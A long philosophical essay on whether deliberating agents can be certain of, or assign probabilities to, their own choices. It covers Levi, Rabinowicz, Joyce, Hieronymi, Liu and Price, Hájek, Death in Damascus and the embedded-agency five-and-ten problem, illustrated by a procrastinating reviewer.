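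## Whether certainty about what you will do removes the choice

So far, q has been the probability of a choice that Procrastinate will face later. Now suppose a week has passed since she agreed to review the paper. She can write the review, which is worth 10, or put it off, which is worth 0. Her record is worse than one in five, and she is certain that she will put this review off like the others. Some philosophers hold that a person who is certain she won't do something cannot still be choosing whether to do it. If they are right, writing the review is no longer one of her options, because she is certain she won't do it.

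### The weak thesis

The slogan for this view, "deliberation crowds out prediction", comes from Levi. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that an agent cannot assign probability one or zero to the acts she is choosing among, from a strong thesis, that she cannot assign them any probability at all. Defenders of the weak thesis include the economist George Shackle and the philosophers Carl Ginet, Richard Jeffrey and Frederic Schick, but their claims differ. Some deny that a chooser can be certain of what she will choose, and others deny that she can believe it or know it.

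Levi accepts the idea but makes two corrections to the wording. The first, a minor one, is that a chooser already assigns probability one to a prediction about her choice, because she is certain that she will take exactly one of her options.

The second correction is that something can have probability one without being absolutely certain. If someone tossed a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads would converge to one half with probability one. Sequences in which it doesn't converge have probability zero, but they are still possible. Levi calls something a serious possibility for an agent if it is consistent with everything she is absolutely certain of. His weak thesis is that an agent making a choice should judge each of her options to be a serious possibility.

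An option can meet this condition and still have probability zero, for example when an agent chooses among infinitely many equally likely points at which to stop a dial. The difference rarely matters when there are only two acts, and Rabinowicz assumes for simplicity that an agent who gives an act probability zero is certain she won't do it.

### Levi's argument

Levi starts from the premise that an act is an option for an agent only if she regards it as a serious possibility, which depends on what she takes for granted and not on what she has the power to do. As Rabinowicz explains, an act she is sure she won't do is therefore not an option for her, even if she believes that she could do it and that it would be better.

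At her desk, Procrastinate is certain that she won't write, so writing is not one of her options. Putting the review off is her only option, so it is trivially the best. Under a theory that ranks her options, putting it off can't be wrong, even though she gets 0 instead of 10.

Levi's weak thesis concerns how an agent should regard her acts while she is choosing among them, and he does not offer it as an excuse for what she does. While she is deciding whether to write, she should not be certain that she won't, because if she stays certain, she is no longer deciding.

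The opposite certainty causes a different problem. Suppose Procrastinate is certain that she will choose rationally, and can see that writing is the rational act. Then she is certain that she won't put it off, so putting it off is no longer an option. If an agent is certain of her own rationality and knows which acts are rational, no act that the theory would forbid is an option for her to begin with. Levi admits that this involves no contradiction. But principles of choice are supposed, at least sometimes, to narrow the available acts to a smaller set of acceptable ones, and here they never would, which is why Levi calls them "vacuously applicable".

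Few people are certain of their own rationality, and Procrastinate has less reason to be than most. Levi argues that she is nevertheless committed to this certainty if she has probabilities for her present acts and if her betting behaviour measures them. Suppose a bookmaker offers her a bet that pays 1 if she writes the review and costs P. She now has four options:

- Write and take the bet: 10 + 1 − P
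- Write and refuse the bet: 10
- Put it off and take the bet: −P
- Put it off and refuse the bet: 0

Suppose a bet pays 1 if Procrastinate writes. At any price below 1, her best option is to buy the bet and write, and at a price of exactly 1, this ties with writing without the bet. She should therefore be willing to pay as much as 1, and someone who will pay that much for such a bet seems to be certain of winning it. By this measure, Procrastinate is certain that she will write, whatever her record, because writing is better. Putting it off then stops being an option, so there is nothing for the theory to rule out. Levi concludes with the strong thesis that a chooser shouldn't have such probabilities for her present acts.

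### Rabinowicz's replies

Rabinowicz objects that the calculation shows only that she would accept the bet together with writing, not that she would accept the bet by itself. If she has any doubt that she will write after buying the bet, she would be foolish to pay 1 for a chance of winning 1. Similarly, a motorist behind a slow vehicle would do well to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve.

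Levi answers that the agent in the example should have no such doubts, because "write and take the bet" is one of her options, and an agent should be certain that she would carry out any option she chose. If she considers the bet by itself, she is treating the writing as outside her control, and so is not deliberating about it.

This answer keeps the price at 1, but it suggests the price reflects her control over the result rather than her expectations about it. Someone who finishes one review in five should pay as much as someone who always finishes. Levi agrees that the price doesn't reveal a degree of belief, and takes this as support for the strong thesis. For the weak thesis, it means the bet gives no independent reason to think choosers are certain of their own rationality.

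Game theorists often assume this certainty. They suppose it is common knowledge that all players are rational, which implies that each player knows she is rational herself. If she can also work out which acts are rational, she knows that she won't do any of the others, which conflicts with the weak thesis. Building on work by Schick, Rabinowicz proposes the weaker assumption that each player believes that everyone *else* is rational, believes that everyone believes this about everyone else, and so on. A player can work out what it would be rational to do without assuming that she will do it.

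This proposal works less well if the thesis also covers later choices, as Schick thinks but Levi does not. Rabinowicz describes a game in which the first player can stop, which gives each player 9, or pass the move to the second. The second can stop, which gives each player 0, or pass the move back. The first player then chooses between 0 for each and 10 for each. She has good reason to pass at the start only if she expects to choose the 10 at the end. If she can't predict her own last move, she may do better to take the 9.

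Rabinowicz grants Levi's condition on options for the sake of argument, but considers it controversial and mentions a milder one, under which an act is not an option if the agent believes both that she won't do it and that she wouldn't do it even if she thought it over. Suppose Procrastinate is certain she will put the review off because she expects to open her email and never think about the review. She may still believe that she might write it if she stopped to consider it. Writing the review is then still an option under the milder condition, but not under Levi's.

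### Joyce: certainty as the end of a choice

The philosopher James Joyce replies that choosers do become certain of what they will do, because that is how a choice ends. In his account, quoted in Liu and Price's *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), an agent's confidence in "I decide to do A" rises and falls during deliberation with how good A looks to her. Deliberation normally stops when she is certain that she decides to do A or certain that she doesn't, and she has then made up her mind. Joyce thinks these beliefs are self-fulfilling, since being certain that she decides to do A makes it true that she decides to do it.

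Joyce adds that a free agent who is deliberating can legitimately ignore her earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. Procrastinate can therefore set her record aside when she is at her desk, but not on Monday, because Joyce limits this freedom to the act the agent is currently deliberating about.

Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, describes a step-by-step model of deliberation that comes from Skyrms. In one version, the agent revises the probability of each act in every round by this rule:

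P_new(A) = P_old(A) × U(A) / Ū

Here U(A) is the act's current expected utility, which must be positive, and Ū is the average expected utility of all her acts, weighted by their current probabilities. Suppose that on Monday agreeing is worth 2 and declining 6, and she starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. The average is 4, so the probability of declining rises to 0.75. In the next two rounds it rises to 0.9 and then to about 0.96. The probability of agreeing shrinks each round but never reaches zero. Joyce requires changes to be gradual because an act whose probability fell straight to zero would drop out of consideration too early.

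This model suggests an answer to the vacuity argument. The agent compares the better act with the worse one before she is certain that she will act rationally, and she becomes certain only at the end of her deliberation.

But the model also gives the weak thesis some support. Because the rule multiplies the old probability, an act that starts with probability zero stays there, however good it would be. If agreeing is worth 9 and declining 6, and she starts with a probability of only 0.01 for agreeing, that probability passes one half in the twelfth round. An agent who deliberates by this rule therefore shouldn't begin certain of what she will choose.

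### Certain, but still up to you

Joyce's chooser becomes certain by deciding, whereas Procrastinate is certain before she decides, based on her past behavior. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that even someone with this kind of certainty still has a choice.

Hieronymi begins by distinguishing predicting from deciding. Someone predicting that she will lose a match considers evidence, such as her opponent's strength, while someone deciding to throw the match considers what she would gain by losing. Both end up expecting to lose, but neither process can replace the other. Suppose neuroscientists who have put a chip in your brain tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. Believing them won't make you walk. To make you walk intentionally, they have to make you decide to walk, and you will decide by considering reasons for walking.

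Some conclude from this difference that you can't regard something as certain while you are deciding about it. Hieronymi's counterexamples are "happy cases", in which you are certain that you will do something you also want to do, such as marrying your partner. An opponent will say that you are certain only because you have already decided. Hieronymi therefore describes a case in which the certainty comes from someone else. A friend who knows you well says that you will adopt a child, and you believe it. But the decision is momentous, you don't yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to, and you haven't made up your mind. As you come to see the reasons that way, you don't need to give up the prediction and, if anything, become more confident that your friend was right.

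Levi could reply that a friend's word rarely makes anyone *absolutely* certain. Another of Hieronymi's examples is more fanciful but harder to answer with this reply. Someone pays neuroscientists to ensure that she decides to take a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning, she decides before 7:30 to stay on the couch, though she is still confident that they will change her mind. At 7:30, she thinks she may as well go, and goes. She can't have decided on the walk already, because she had just decided against it. An opponent has to say that by 7:30 she had lost her confidence or was no longer aware of it, but nothing in the story suggests either.

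Hieronymi argues that an outcome can be certain and still depend on your decision. Other outcomes are beyond your control whether or not they are certain. Someone may have a genetic condition that gives her a 30 per cent chance of a terminal illness, whatever she does. It is certain that you will die someday, and no decision will change that either. Hieronymi recommends a "fatalistic attitude" to both, which means accepting that they don't depend on your decisions and planning around them. In the happy cases this attitude would be a mistake, since the outcome is certain partly because your decision is.

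The opposing argument is that a chooser must regard the future as open, and that nobody can regard it as both open and certain. Hieronymi, in *Decision and Prediction*, a handout on the same argument, replies that "open" can mean either that the future depends on the chooser's decision or that she is unsure how she will decide. She has to regard the future as open only in the first sense. She also doesn't have to imagine the alternative in any detail, just as people can settle whether twice two is four without imagining a world in which it isn't.

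The happy cases also bear on how we explain Procrastinate's trouble on Monday. A witness may decide to take the stand partly because she is confident that she will tell the truth. Hieronymi argues that if the witness can use evidence of her own steadfastness in this way, it can't be wrong in itself for Procrastinate to use evidence of her own weakness. The trouble is that Procrastinate's reasons for acting point to a future in which she writes the review, while the evidence points to one in which she doesn't, and the two can't both happen.

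The agent's best remedy is to change the prediction, for instance by making a side bet that gives her more to lose if she fails. Otherwise Hieronymi thinks the agent should decline, because it would be irresponsible to rely only on a firmer resolution when the student bears the risk. But if she plans around next week's decision, she still treats it as someone else's. Hieronymi regards this disunity as an ordinary kind of weakness of will.

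A week later, at her desk, Procrastinate can no longer decline. On Hieronymi's account, whatever she intentionally does there will result from her decision, and if her prediction comes true, she will have decided badly. On Levi's condition, she has no decision to make as long as she stays certain. Hieronymi's account is more plausible here, because whether she writes the review depends on her decision just as much as it would if she were unsure. But the account doesn't explain how a decision theory can calculate the value of an act she is certain she won't do.

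### The value of an act with probability zero

To calculate the expected utility of an act A, Procrastinate needs P(O | A), the probability of each outcome O given A. The usual definition is a ratio:

P(O | A) = P(O and A) / P(A)

If she is certain that she won't do A, then P(A) and P(O and A) are both zero. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that the ratio P(O and A)/P(A) is then 0/0, which is undefined. So if she is certain that she won't write, she can't work out the expected utility of writing or compare it with that of putting it off. Taken literally, the formula restricts her options much as Levi's condition does.

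There are several ways around this. Liu and Price note that Frank Ramsey and others treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by the ratio. Ramsey thought that a person could have a degree of belief in one thing given another without having a definite degree of belief in the second. Rabinowicz suggests that we could require only that the agent's probabilities be extendable, in principle, to a complete set that obeys the ratio wherever P(A) is above zero.

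Joyce favours causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about and uses a formula that doesn't contain P(A):

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Each K is a hypothesis about how outcomes depend on what the agent does, and u(A, K) is the utility of doing A if K is true. Suppose Procrastinate assigns a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that a finished review would win the student the first-rate offer, worth 10, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that it would come too late and be worth 0. Writing then has an expected utility of 9, even if Procrastinate is certain that she won't write.

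So the undefined ratio doesn't show that writing is no longer an option. But all these repairs rely on her beliefs about what would happen if she did something she is sure she won't do. Those beliefs can be wrong in a way that more reasoning doesn't correct.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant study agents that are part of the world they reason about, including AI systems that might know their own source code. Such an agent might be able to prove what it will do. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants only money. The problem consists of two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code:

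- The universe pays 10 if the agent takes the $10 and 5 if it takes the $5.
- The agent spends some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes the $5, the universe pays x, and if the agent takes the $10, the universe pays y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

If the agent searches for such a proof for long enough, it always takes the $5, though we would expect it to find no proof and take the $10.

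The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, the universe pays 5, and if the agent takes the $10, the universe pays 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent's search will eventually find the proof.
2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent takes the $5.
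3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10. In standard logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of P is true too.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can establish this.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and P is true. But the second half of P is true only because the agent takes the $5, and it takes the $5 because it has proved P. Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof". The ratio gave no value for the act that the agent won't do, whereas here the agent assigns the better act a definite but wrong value.

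The result depends partly on the agent's design, since this agent takes the $10 only if it finds no proof that favours the $5. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that searches for proofs about what each act pays, starting with the shortest, and uses the first one it finds. That agent takes the $10 because the correct proof is very short. But if someone replaces the universe with an equivalent program that is harder to predict, the shortest proof may be spurious.

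People don't seem to have this problem. A person who knows that she will take the $10 might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5." The thought is absurd but harmless, because it is about the worse bill. The formal agent is certain that it will take the $5, and its absurd belief is about the $10. Procrastinate would be in a similar position if she were convinced that any review she forced herself to write would be useless. As long as she never wrote one, no experience would correct that belief.

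### Keeping every probability above zero

An obvious remedy is to ensure that the agent is never completely certain of what it will do. It may know its own code perfectly, but it can't be sure that its hardware will work. If every act has a probability above zero, the probabilities conditional on each act are always defined.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that a little uncertainty is often not enough. If an agent is 95 per cent sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still work within that 95 per cent. Nor does giving an option a probability above zero guarantee a sensible comparison. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would also do many harmful things, so the expected utility of going right is very low, even if the right path itself is safe. An agent that always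 goes left for this reason is making a mistake. Joyce's formula doesn't need an option to have a probability above zero to compare it with others.

A more active remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each act with some small probability. One way to do this is to have the agent take a different act whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as special and learn nothing from them about the others. Over many similar games, it can then learn what each act leads to. If it takes the $5 at random in one game out of a hundred and the $10 in the rest, exploring costs it an average of five cents a game, while an agent stuck with a spurious proof loses five dollars every game.

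Exploration can still mislead an agent when the result depends on whether others can predict its actions. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants a guard who would never steal. The interviewer may be unable to predict a single random theft, or may see no point in punishing it, so stealing works out well when the agent tries it as an experiment. If the agent then made stealing its normal policy, the interviewer would see that it was untrustworthy.

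## Whether a chooser can have any probability for the act being chosen

Suppose Procrastinate is no longer certain that she will put the review off but thinks it 80 per cent likely. The weak thesis allows this, since it excludes only certainty. The strong thesis rules it out, because on that view she has no act credence at all, not even a vague one, while she is deciding whether to write the review.

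Spohn defended this view in 1977 as a rule for decision theorists, writing that an adequate model "must not explicitly or implicitly contain any subjective probabilities for acts". He argued that credences about acts play no part in a choice and that nobody could discover them by offering the chooser bets. The thesis concerns only unconditional probabilities. Rabinowicz notes that a chooser may still have a conditional probability for an act, such as the probability of staying indoors if it snows.

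### What an act's own probability adds to its value

According to Spohn, a decision maker chooses the act she likes most, however probable or improbable it is. How much she likes an act depends on what she thinks would result from it and how much she values those results. The expected-utility formula supports this. On Monday, Procrastinate thinks that if she agrees, she will write the review with probability 0.2. If she also thinks it 50 per cent likely that she will agree, the probability that she will agree and review is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, and:

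P(review | agree) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2

If she thinks she is only 5 per cent likely to agree, the calculation is 0.01 / 0.05, which is again 0.2. Her probability for agreeing multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction, so it cancels out and agreeing is worth 2 in both cases.

Levi argues similarly that probabilities are useful in deliberation because they help determine expected values. He calls a probability that can't do so "a useless epiphenomenon", but he does not say that having one is incoherent.

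In a passage that Liu and Price quote, Joyce also calls act probabilities epiphenomena and agrees that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". But Joyce thinks we need act probabilities to explain how deliberation leads to action. Someone who regards an act as under her control is certain that she will do it if she decides to. If she also has a probability for deciding to do it, she must have one for the act. Liu and Price point out that being certain what would follow a decision doesn't by itself give her a probability for making that decision. Joyce's case therefore depends on the model in which people make up their minds by gradually becoming confident of what they will decide.

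Rabinowicz replies that a useless probability need not be harmful. Suppose that last week Procrastinate had a well-supported estimate of how likely she was to write today. Sitting down to decide gives her no new evidence against it, so it is unclear why she should discard it. The estimate may even save her time, because an unattractive act that she is unlikely to choose deserves little thought. Spohn answered in correspondence that this argument treats decision theory as a theory of how people deliberate, which he said is a different subject.

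Even if Spohn is right about the purpose of decision theory, people may have credences about their own acts that the theory ignores. Edward Elliott makes this point by analogy with Leonard Savage's standard theory, in which the value a person places on events outside her control, such as rain, doesn't affect her choice. Nobody concludes from this that she doesn't care whether it rains.

### Betting on your own choice

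Decision theorists often measure a person's probability by the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet. If her price is 90 for a bet that pays 200 if it rains, her probability for rain is 0.45. Only the ratio of price to prize matters, so her price for a prize of 20 should be 9.

Spohn argues that bets on one's own acts don't work this way. On Monday, agreeing is worth 2 to Procrastinate and declining is worth 6. If she bets that she will agree and then does, she also gains the bet's prize minus its price. She does best to buy the bet and agree if this net gain is more than 4, and to refuse the bet and decline if it is less than 4.

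| Price | Prize | Price ÷ prize | Net gain | Value of betting and agreeing | Her best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.67 | 5 | 7 | Bet and agree |
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 2 | 4 | Refuse the bet and decline |
| 96 | 101 | 0.95 | 5 | 7 | Bet and agree |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 | 5 | Refuse the bet and decline |

She should buy one bet priced at two thirds of its prize and refuse another with the same ratio of price to prize. She should even buy a bet at 95 per cent of its prize while refusing one at 25 per cent. No single ratio fits all these choices, so if a probability is a betting ratio, she has no probability for agreeing.

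Rabinowicz objects that this assumes she is certain to agree once she has bet. If she paid 10 for the first bet and then declined, she would end up with 6 − 10, or −4. Let r be the probability that she would agree after buying it. Buying the bet is then worth 7r − 4(1 − r), which is more than 6 only if r is above about 0.91. For the bet that costs 96, r has to be above about 0.99. The price therefore matters unless she is certain that she will act rationally, and that certainty conflicts with the weak thesis.

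Rabinowicz then gives a version of the argument that doesn't need this certainty. Before anyone offers Procrastinate a bet, she thinks she will probably decline. If someone offers her a net gain of 5, she will probably take the bet and agree, so the offer changes the probability it was supposed to measure.

This version may prove too much. A bet made on Monday would also give her an extra reason to write the review next week, so by the same argument she would have no probabilities for her later acts either. A defender could measure those probabilities by supposing that she would forget the bet as soon as she made it, although it would still pay out. But she can't forget a bet on agreeing before she decides whether to agree, because she chooses whether to bet and whether to agree at the same time.

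Rabinowicz accepts that a chooser has no betting ratio for her present acts, but concludes that bets are sometimes a poor measure of probability. Joyce likewise holds that credences about one's own acts are coherent but hard to measure. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* gives an everyday example. A person may be very confident that she will fall asleep tonight, but the chance to win a million dollars by doing so might keep her awake with worry.

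Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that wouldn't influence the choice. Procrastinate promises to trade a bet on her agreeing, with a prize of 10, and the other party will decide later whether she has to buy it or sell it. She has no idea which, so the promise gives her no reason to agree or to decline. Suppose her probability for agreeing is 0.3. At a price of 3, buying and selling both have an expected value of zero. On average, she would lose 1 if she had to buy at a price of 4 or sell at a price of 2. If she judges each promise by the worse of its two expected values, she will accept only a price of 3, which reveals her probability. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely completely uncertain about what the other party will do. The result also depends on her rule for choosing under uncertainty, and by Levi's rule she would refuse even the price of 3.

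The strong thesis does follow, however, if we define a person's probabilities by her choices among bets. Liu and Price show this for Frank Ramsey's theory of 1926, in which a degree of belief is a disposition to choose some gambles over others. They compare the agent's choices to a bank of switches, from whose settings we can tell what she believes. A gamble on one of the settings only adds a reward for choosing it, so her response can show what she wants but not what she expects.

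Liu and Price add that Ramsey's theory is easy to extend to include act credences. If a digital assistant on Procrastinate's phone used her past behaviour to estimate how likely she was to agree, a theorist could use that estimate wherever Procrastinate had no credence of her own. Whether the strong thesis is true therefore depends partly on what we count as a credence and what we count as an agent.

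### Credences that vanish and return

Hájek also objects to what the strong thesis implies about a person's other beliefs. Suppose that in the afternoon a diner thinks there is an even chance that she will order red wine tonight. According to the thesis, her probability disappears when she begins to deliberate at seven and returns once she has chosen. On the standard Bayesian view, people should revise their probabilities only in response to evidence, and she hasn't received any that would justify this change. The gap also conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires her present credence to equal the average of the credences she expects to have at a later time, because she will have no credence to average while she is deliberating.

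Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer with the example of a detective. (DARC, short for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences", is Hájek's name for the strong thesis.) Until lunch, Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still working out what it means. A constable who reported that she was 75 per cent confident would mislead people, but he has no better figure to give. Her credence is suspended until she finishes thinking. If she had known before lunch that she would spend the afternoon this way, she too would have violated the Reflection Principle, read literally. Liu and Price think such gaps in credence are harmless and compare them to an airport arrivals board whose flaps are still turning.

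The example shows that a gap in someone's credences need not be irrational, but it doesn't show that every chooser has one. Marple has found new evidence, while the diner has only begun to think. Liu and Price accept this difference and explain the diner's gap separately. Marple's old credence of 75 per cent also probably still has some use. If the cook asked her that afternoon whether to lock the kitchen door against the butler, it would be a better guide than having no credence at all.

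Hájek next objects that the gaps in a chooser's probabilities would spread beyond his own acts. Suppose a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he had a probability for her worrying, he would have to give the same probability to going to Iraq. Under the strong thesis he can have no probability for going to Iraq, so he can have none for her worrying either.

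The same thing happens to Procrastinate on Monday. Suppose the student will get the first-rate offer only if Procrastinate writes the review. If she thought the student had a 0.1 chance of that offer, then with q at 0.2 this would commit her to a probability of 0.5 for agreeing. So while she is deciding, she can't have an overall probability that the student will get the offer. Rabinowicz notes that Spohn and Levi accept this consequence. Liu and Price accept a similar one for Marple, who must also suspend her credence that the butler will strike again.

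This is not a problem for Procrastinate in Monday's choice, because she needs only the probability of the offer given each answer. It is more troublesome when a decision takes a long time. Hájek imagines someone choosing between jobs at two universities. Before she decides, one university raises its salary offer by $10,000, and it seems natural for her to think it more likely that she will go there. She may also have to decide in the meantime whether to renew her lease, and for that she needs some idea of how likely she is to move.

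### Why an onlooker may be better placed

Under the strong thesis, onlookers can have a probability for what a person will do when she can't have one herself. Hájek finds this odd, because she usually has more evidence than they do. A waiter may be 80 per cent sure that a regular customer will order red wine. The customer remembers the same dinners and can also notice a slight inclination towards red that nobody else can detect. In another of Hájek's cases, you read a detailed account of someone's options, tastes and habits, predict what that person will choose, and then discover that the person is you. It would be strange if this discovery meant you could no longer make the prediction.

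Huw Price argues that a chooser's authority over her own acts "trumps" any prediction of them. Hájek replies that, if so, it is the onlookers who should lack credences, because they don't have the information that gives her this authority.

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price explain the difference in another way, using Richard Moran's account of "transparency". If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you search your memory for evidence of what you believed. If they ask whether you believe it is raining now, you answer by considering whether it is raining. Moran says the same of action. A person asked what she is going to do now normally considers what she has reason to do, and she knows the answer by deciding. Liu and Price conclude that while she is finding out what she will do in this way, she can't also find out by predicting her own behavior.

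Liu and Price give the example of a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks him whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. The guest answers the first question by making a decision and the second by making a prediction. After a week of wrong predictions, the owner sarcastically asks whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast *today*. Liu and Price argue that the second question now only repeats the first, because the guest can answer it only by deciding.

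Hájek replies to the general idea that nobody can be a chooser and a predictor at once. People have many credences they are not attending to, so a person could keep a prediction of her choice while thinking about the reasons for it. Groups also deliberate, and we often attribute credences to them, although a group has no inner point of view that could switch between choosing and predicting.

Liu and Price agree that a person may keep a record of an earlier prediction, or carry a phone that predicts her choice while she makes it. They deny that either prediction is her own view of what she will do, because neither involves taking responsibility for the decision. They compare consulting these predictions to asking a phone's assistant about a disputed tennis call while waiting for the electronic line-calling system, since the assistant may predict the ruling but has no authority to make it.

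Liu and Price therefore defend a narrower claim than Spohn's rule. While a person is deciding, she can't have a credence in her own act that is based on evidence about herself, but she can have one that comes from deliberating, even if her decision is still tentative. This also helps with another of Hájek's examples, in which a diner can surely judge that she is more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol. Liu and Price can say that she knows this because she has already ruled out the petrol.

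Joyce opposes the strong thesis but defends a principle very close to this one, that a deliberating agent may ignore her earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. He calls it the Evidential Autonomy Thesis and bases it on David Velleman's idea that some beliefs make themselves true. Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about whether to call an intention a kind of belief. They also consider Joyce's principle too weak, because it suggests that the evidence still bears on the agent's question and she is merely allowed to ignore it. They think she has stopped asking the question that the evidence would answer.

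This agreement is of limited help to Procrastinate. Joyce restricts the principle to acts that the agent regards as depending only on the outcome of her decision. Opening the file may be such an act, but writing a review takes hours. Judging by her record, she could sincerely decide to write it and be answering email twenty minutes later.

### A middle view

Vavova argues in *Deliberation and prediction* that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't exclude it. The main example comes from Berislav Marušić. A woman who has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions is thinking of running a marathon. In a second version, she always keeps her resolutions, but she can run only if she wins a place in a lottery, which has a 30 per cent chance of happening. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both versions, but she can decide to keep training and can't decide to win a lottery.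 If she treated her own record like the lottery's odds, she would be wrong about what is up to her, and she might cause herself to fail.

Vavova thinks ignoring the record would also be a mistake, because it shows that the task is difficult. A smoker who overlooks how often people fail to quit may try to stop during a stressful period with nobody to help. A woman considering a career in philosophy, where women held an estimated 16.6 per cent of full-time posts, can use the statistics to see that she will need support, without taking them to settle whether she will stay.

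Vavova sketches two ways to express this in terms of probabilities. The runner's confidence that she will fail might be lower than the objective chance of failure, on the grounds that statistics don't constrain a free decision as they do a lottery, but this would violate the Principal Principle. Or she might regard her record as weaker evidence than the lottery's odds, and so be less sure that 30 per cent is the right figure. But as with Procrastinate's uncertainty about q, being less sure of the figure makes no difference to a single choice unless it changes her average estimate or she can learn more before choosing.

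The marathon example is also mostly about later acts. When the runner signs up, she isn't yet deciding whether to train on a wet morning two months later. The 30 per cent is a follow-through probability, and she could use it when deciding whether to sign up even if the strong thesis were true.

### Death in Damascus

In some cases a person's probability for her own act affects what a decision theory recommends. Rabinowicz uses one such case, Death in Damascus, against Spohn's claim that act credences have no use. Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the case into decision theory in 1978. A traveller in Damascus can stay there or go to Aleppo. Death has predicted which city he will choose and is waiting there. The traveller will survive only if he chooses the other city. Suppose that Death's prediction is 90 per cent reliable, whichever city the traveller chooses.

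Let p be the traveller's probability for going to Aleppo. His probability that Death is in Aleppo is then:

P(Death in Aleppo) = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

He would survive in Damascus if Death is in Aleppo, and in Aleppo if Death is in Damascus. His probabilities of surviving are therefore:

- In Aleppo: 0.9 − 0.8p
- In Damascus: 0.1 + 0.8p

Causal decision theory compares these two figures, because nothing the traveller does now can change where Death is. If p is 0.2, his chance of surviving is 0.74 in Aleppo and 0.26 in Damascus, so he should go to Aleppo. If p is 0.8, the figures are reversed and he should stay in Damascus. Evidential decision theory evaluates each act by the probability of surviving given that he does it. That probability is 0.1 for both cities whatever p is, so p makes no difference, just as it made none for Procrastinate.

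In causal decision theory, the more the traveller expects to go to one city, the better the other looks. This instability led decision theorists to ask whether a choice is ratifiable, Richard Jeffrey's term for an act that still looks at least as good as the alternatives supposing you have decided on it. Neither of the traveller's acts is ratifiable. If he has decided on Aleppo, p is close to 1, and his chance of surviving is about 0.1 there and 0.9 in Damascus. If he has decided to stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks better by the same margin.

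Brian Skyrms's deliberational dynamics describes what happens if the traveller keeps adjusting his probabilities. When Procrastinate used this method on Monday, the utilities of agreeing and declining stayed fixed, so her probability for the better act grew towards 1. The traveller's utilities depend on p, so he has to recalculate them in every round. Suppose surviving is worth 1 and dying 0, and p starts at 0.2. By the same updating rule, p rises to about 0.42, then 0.48, then 0.50. At 0.5 the two cities are equally good, and he has no reason to adjust further. If he had instead become certain in each round that he would choose the city that then looked better, he would have switched back and forth for ever.

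The process need not end at one half. Suppose surviving is worth 10 and the journey to Aleppo reduces the total by 1. If p is the chooser's probability of going, then going is worth 8 − 8p and staying is worth 1 + 8p. These are equal when p is about 0.44.

Frank Arntzenius calls the result of such a process a "mixed decision". The final probabilities describe the traveller's state of mind at the end of rational deliberation, and they need not be close to 0 or 1. But he still has to spend tomorrow in one of the cities, and he can't use expected utility to choose between them because they now look equally good.

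Act credences have a similar role in game theory. Skyrms used these dynamics to derive several equilibrium concepts from expected utility maximization. In his 1987 argument for another concept, correlated equilibrium, Robert Aumann gives every player a probability for each combination of the players' acts, including her own. Rabinowicz doesn't know whether that argument could hold if the strong thesis is true.

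Levi would rather give up causal decision theory than the strong thesis. If the traveller thinks there is a 0.5 chance that Death is in Aleppo, he can work out that p is (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 0.5. So if he has no act credence, he has no probability for where Death is, and causal decision theory lacks the probabilities it needs. Levi draws this conclusion about Newcomb's problem, another puzzle about a predictor, and says that such predicaments "are not proper decision problems". This is hard to accept for Death in Damascus, since the traveller has to choose a city and has good reason to wonder where Death is.

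Liu and Price's narrower thesis avoids this result. They allow act credences that come from tentative decisions, so p can represent how far the traveller has made up his mind. But he then uses that state of mind as evidence about Death's prediction, so his act credence affects his choice.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Act credences are also central to a formal theory of artificial agents. In standard reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, an agent may predict how its environment will respond to an action, but the theory treats the agent's own way of choosing as separate from that environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent starts with probabilities for many possible "universes", each of which includes the agent,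 its surroundings and any other agents. As it acts and observes, it shifts its probabilities towards the universes that predicted both its actions and its observations well. Taking an action it didn't expect can therefore change its beliefs about itself and about other agents like it.

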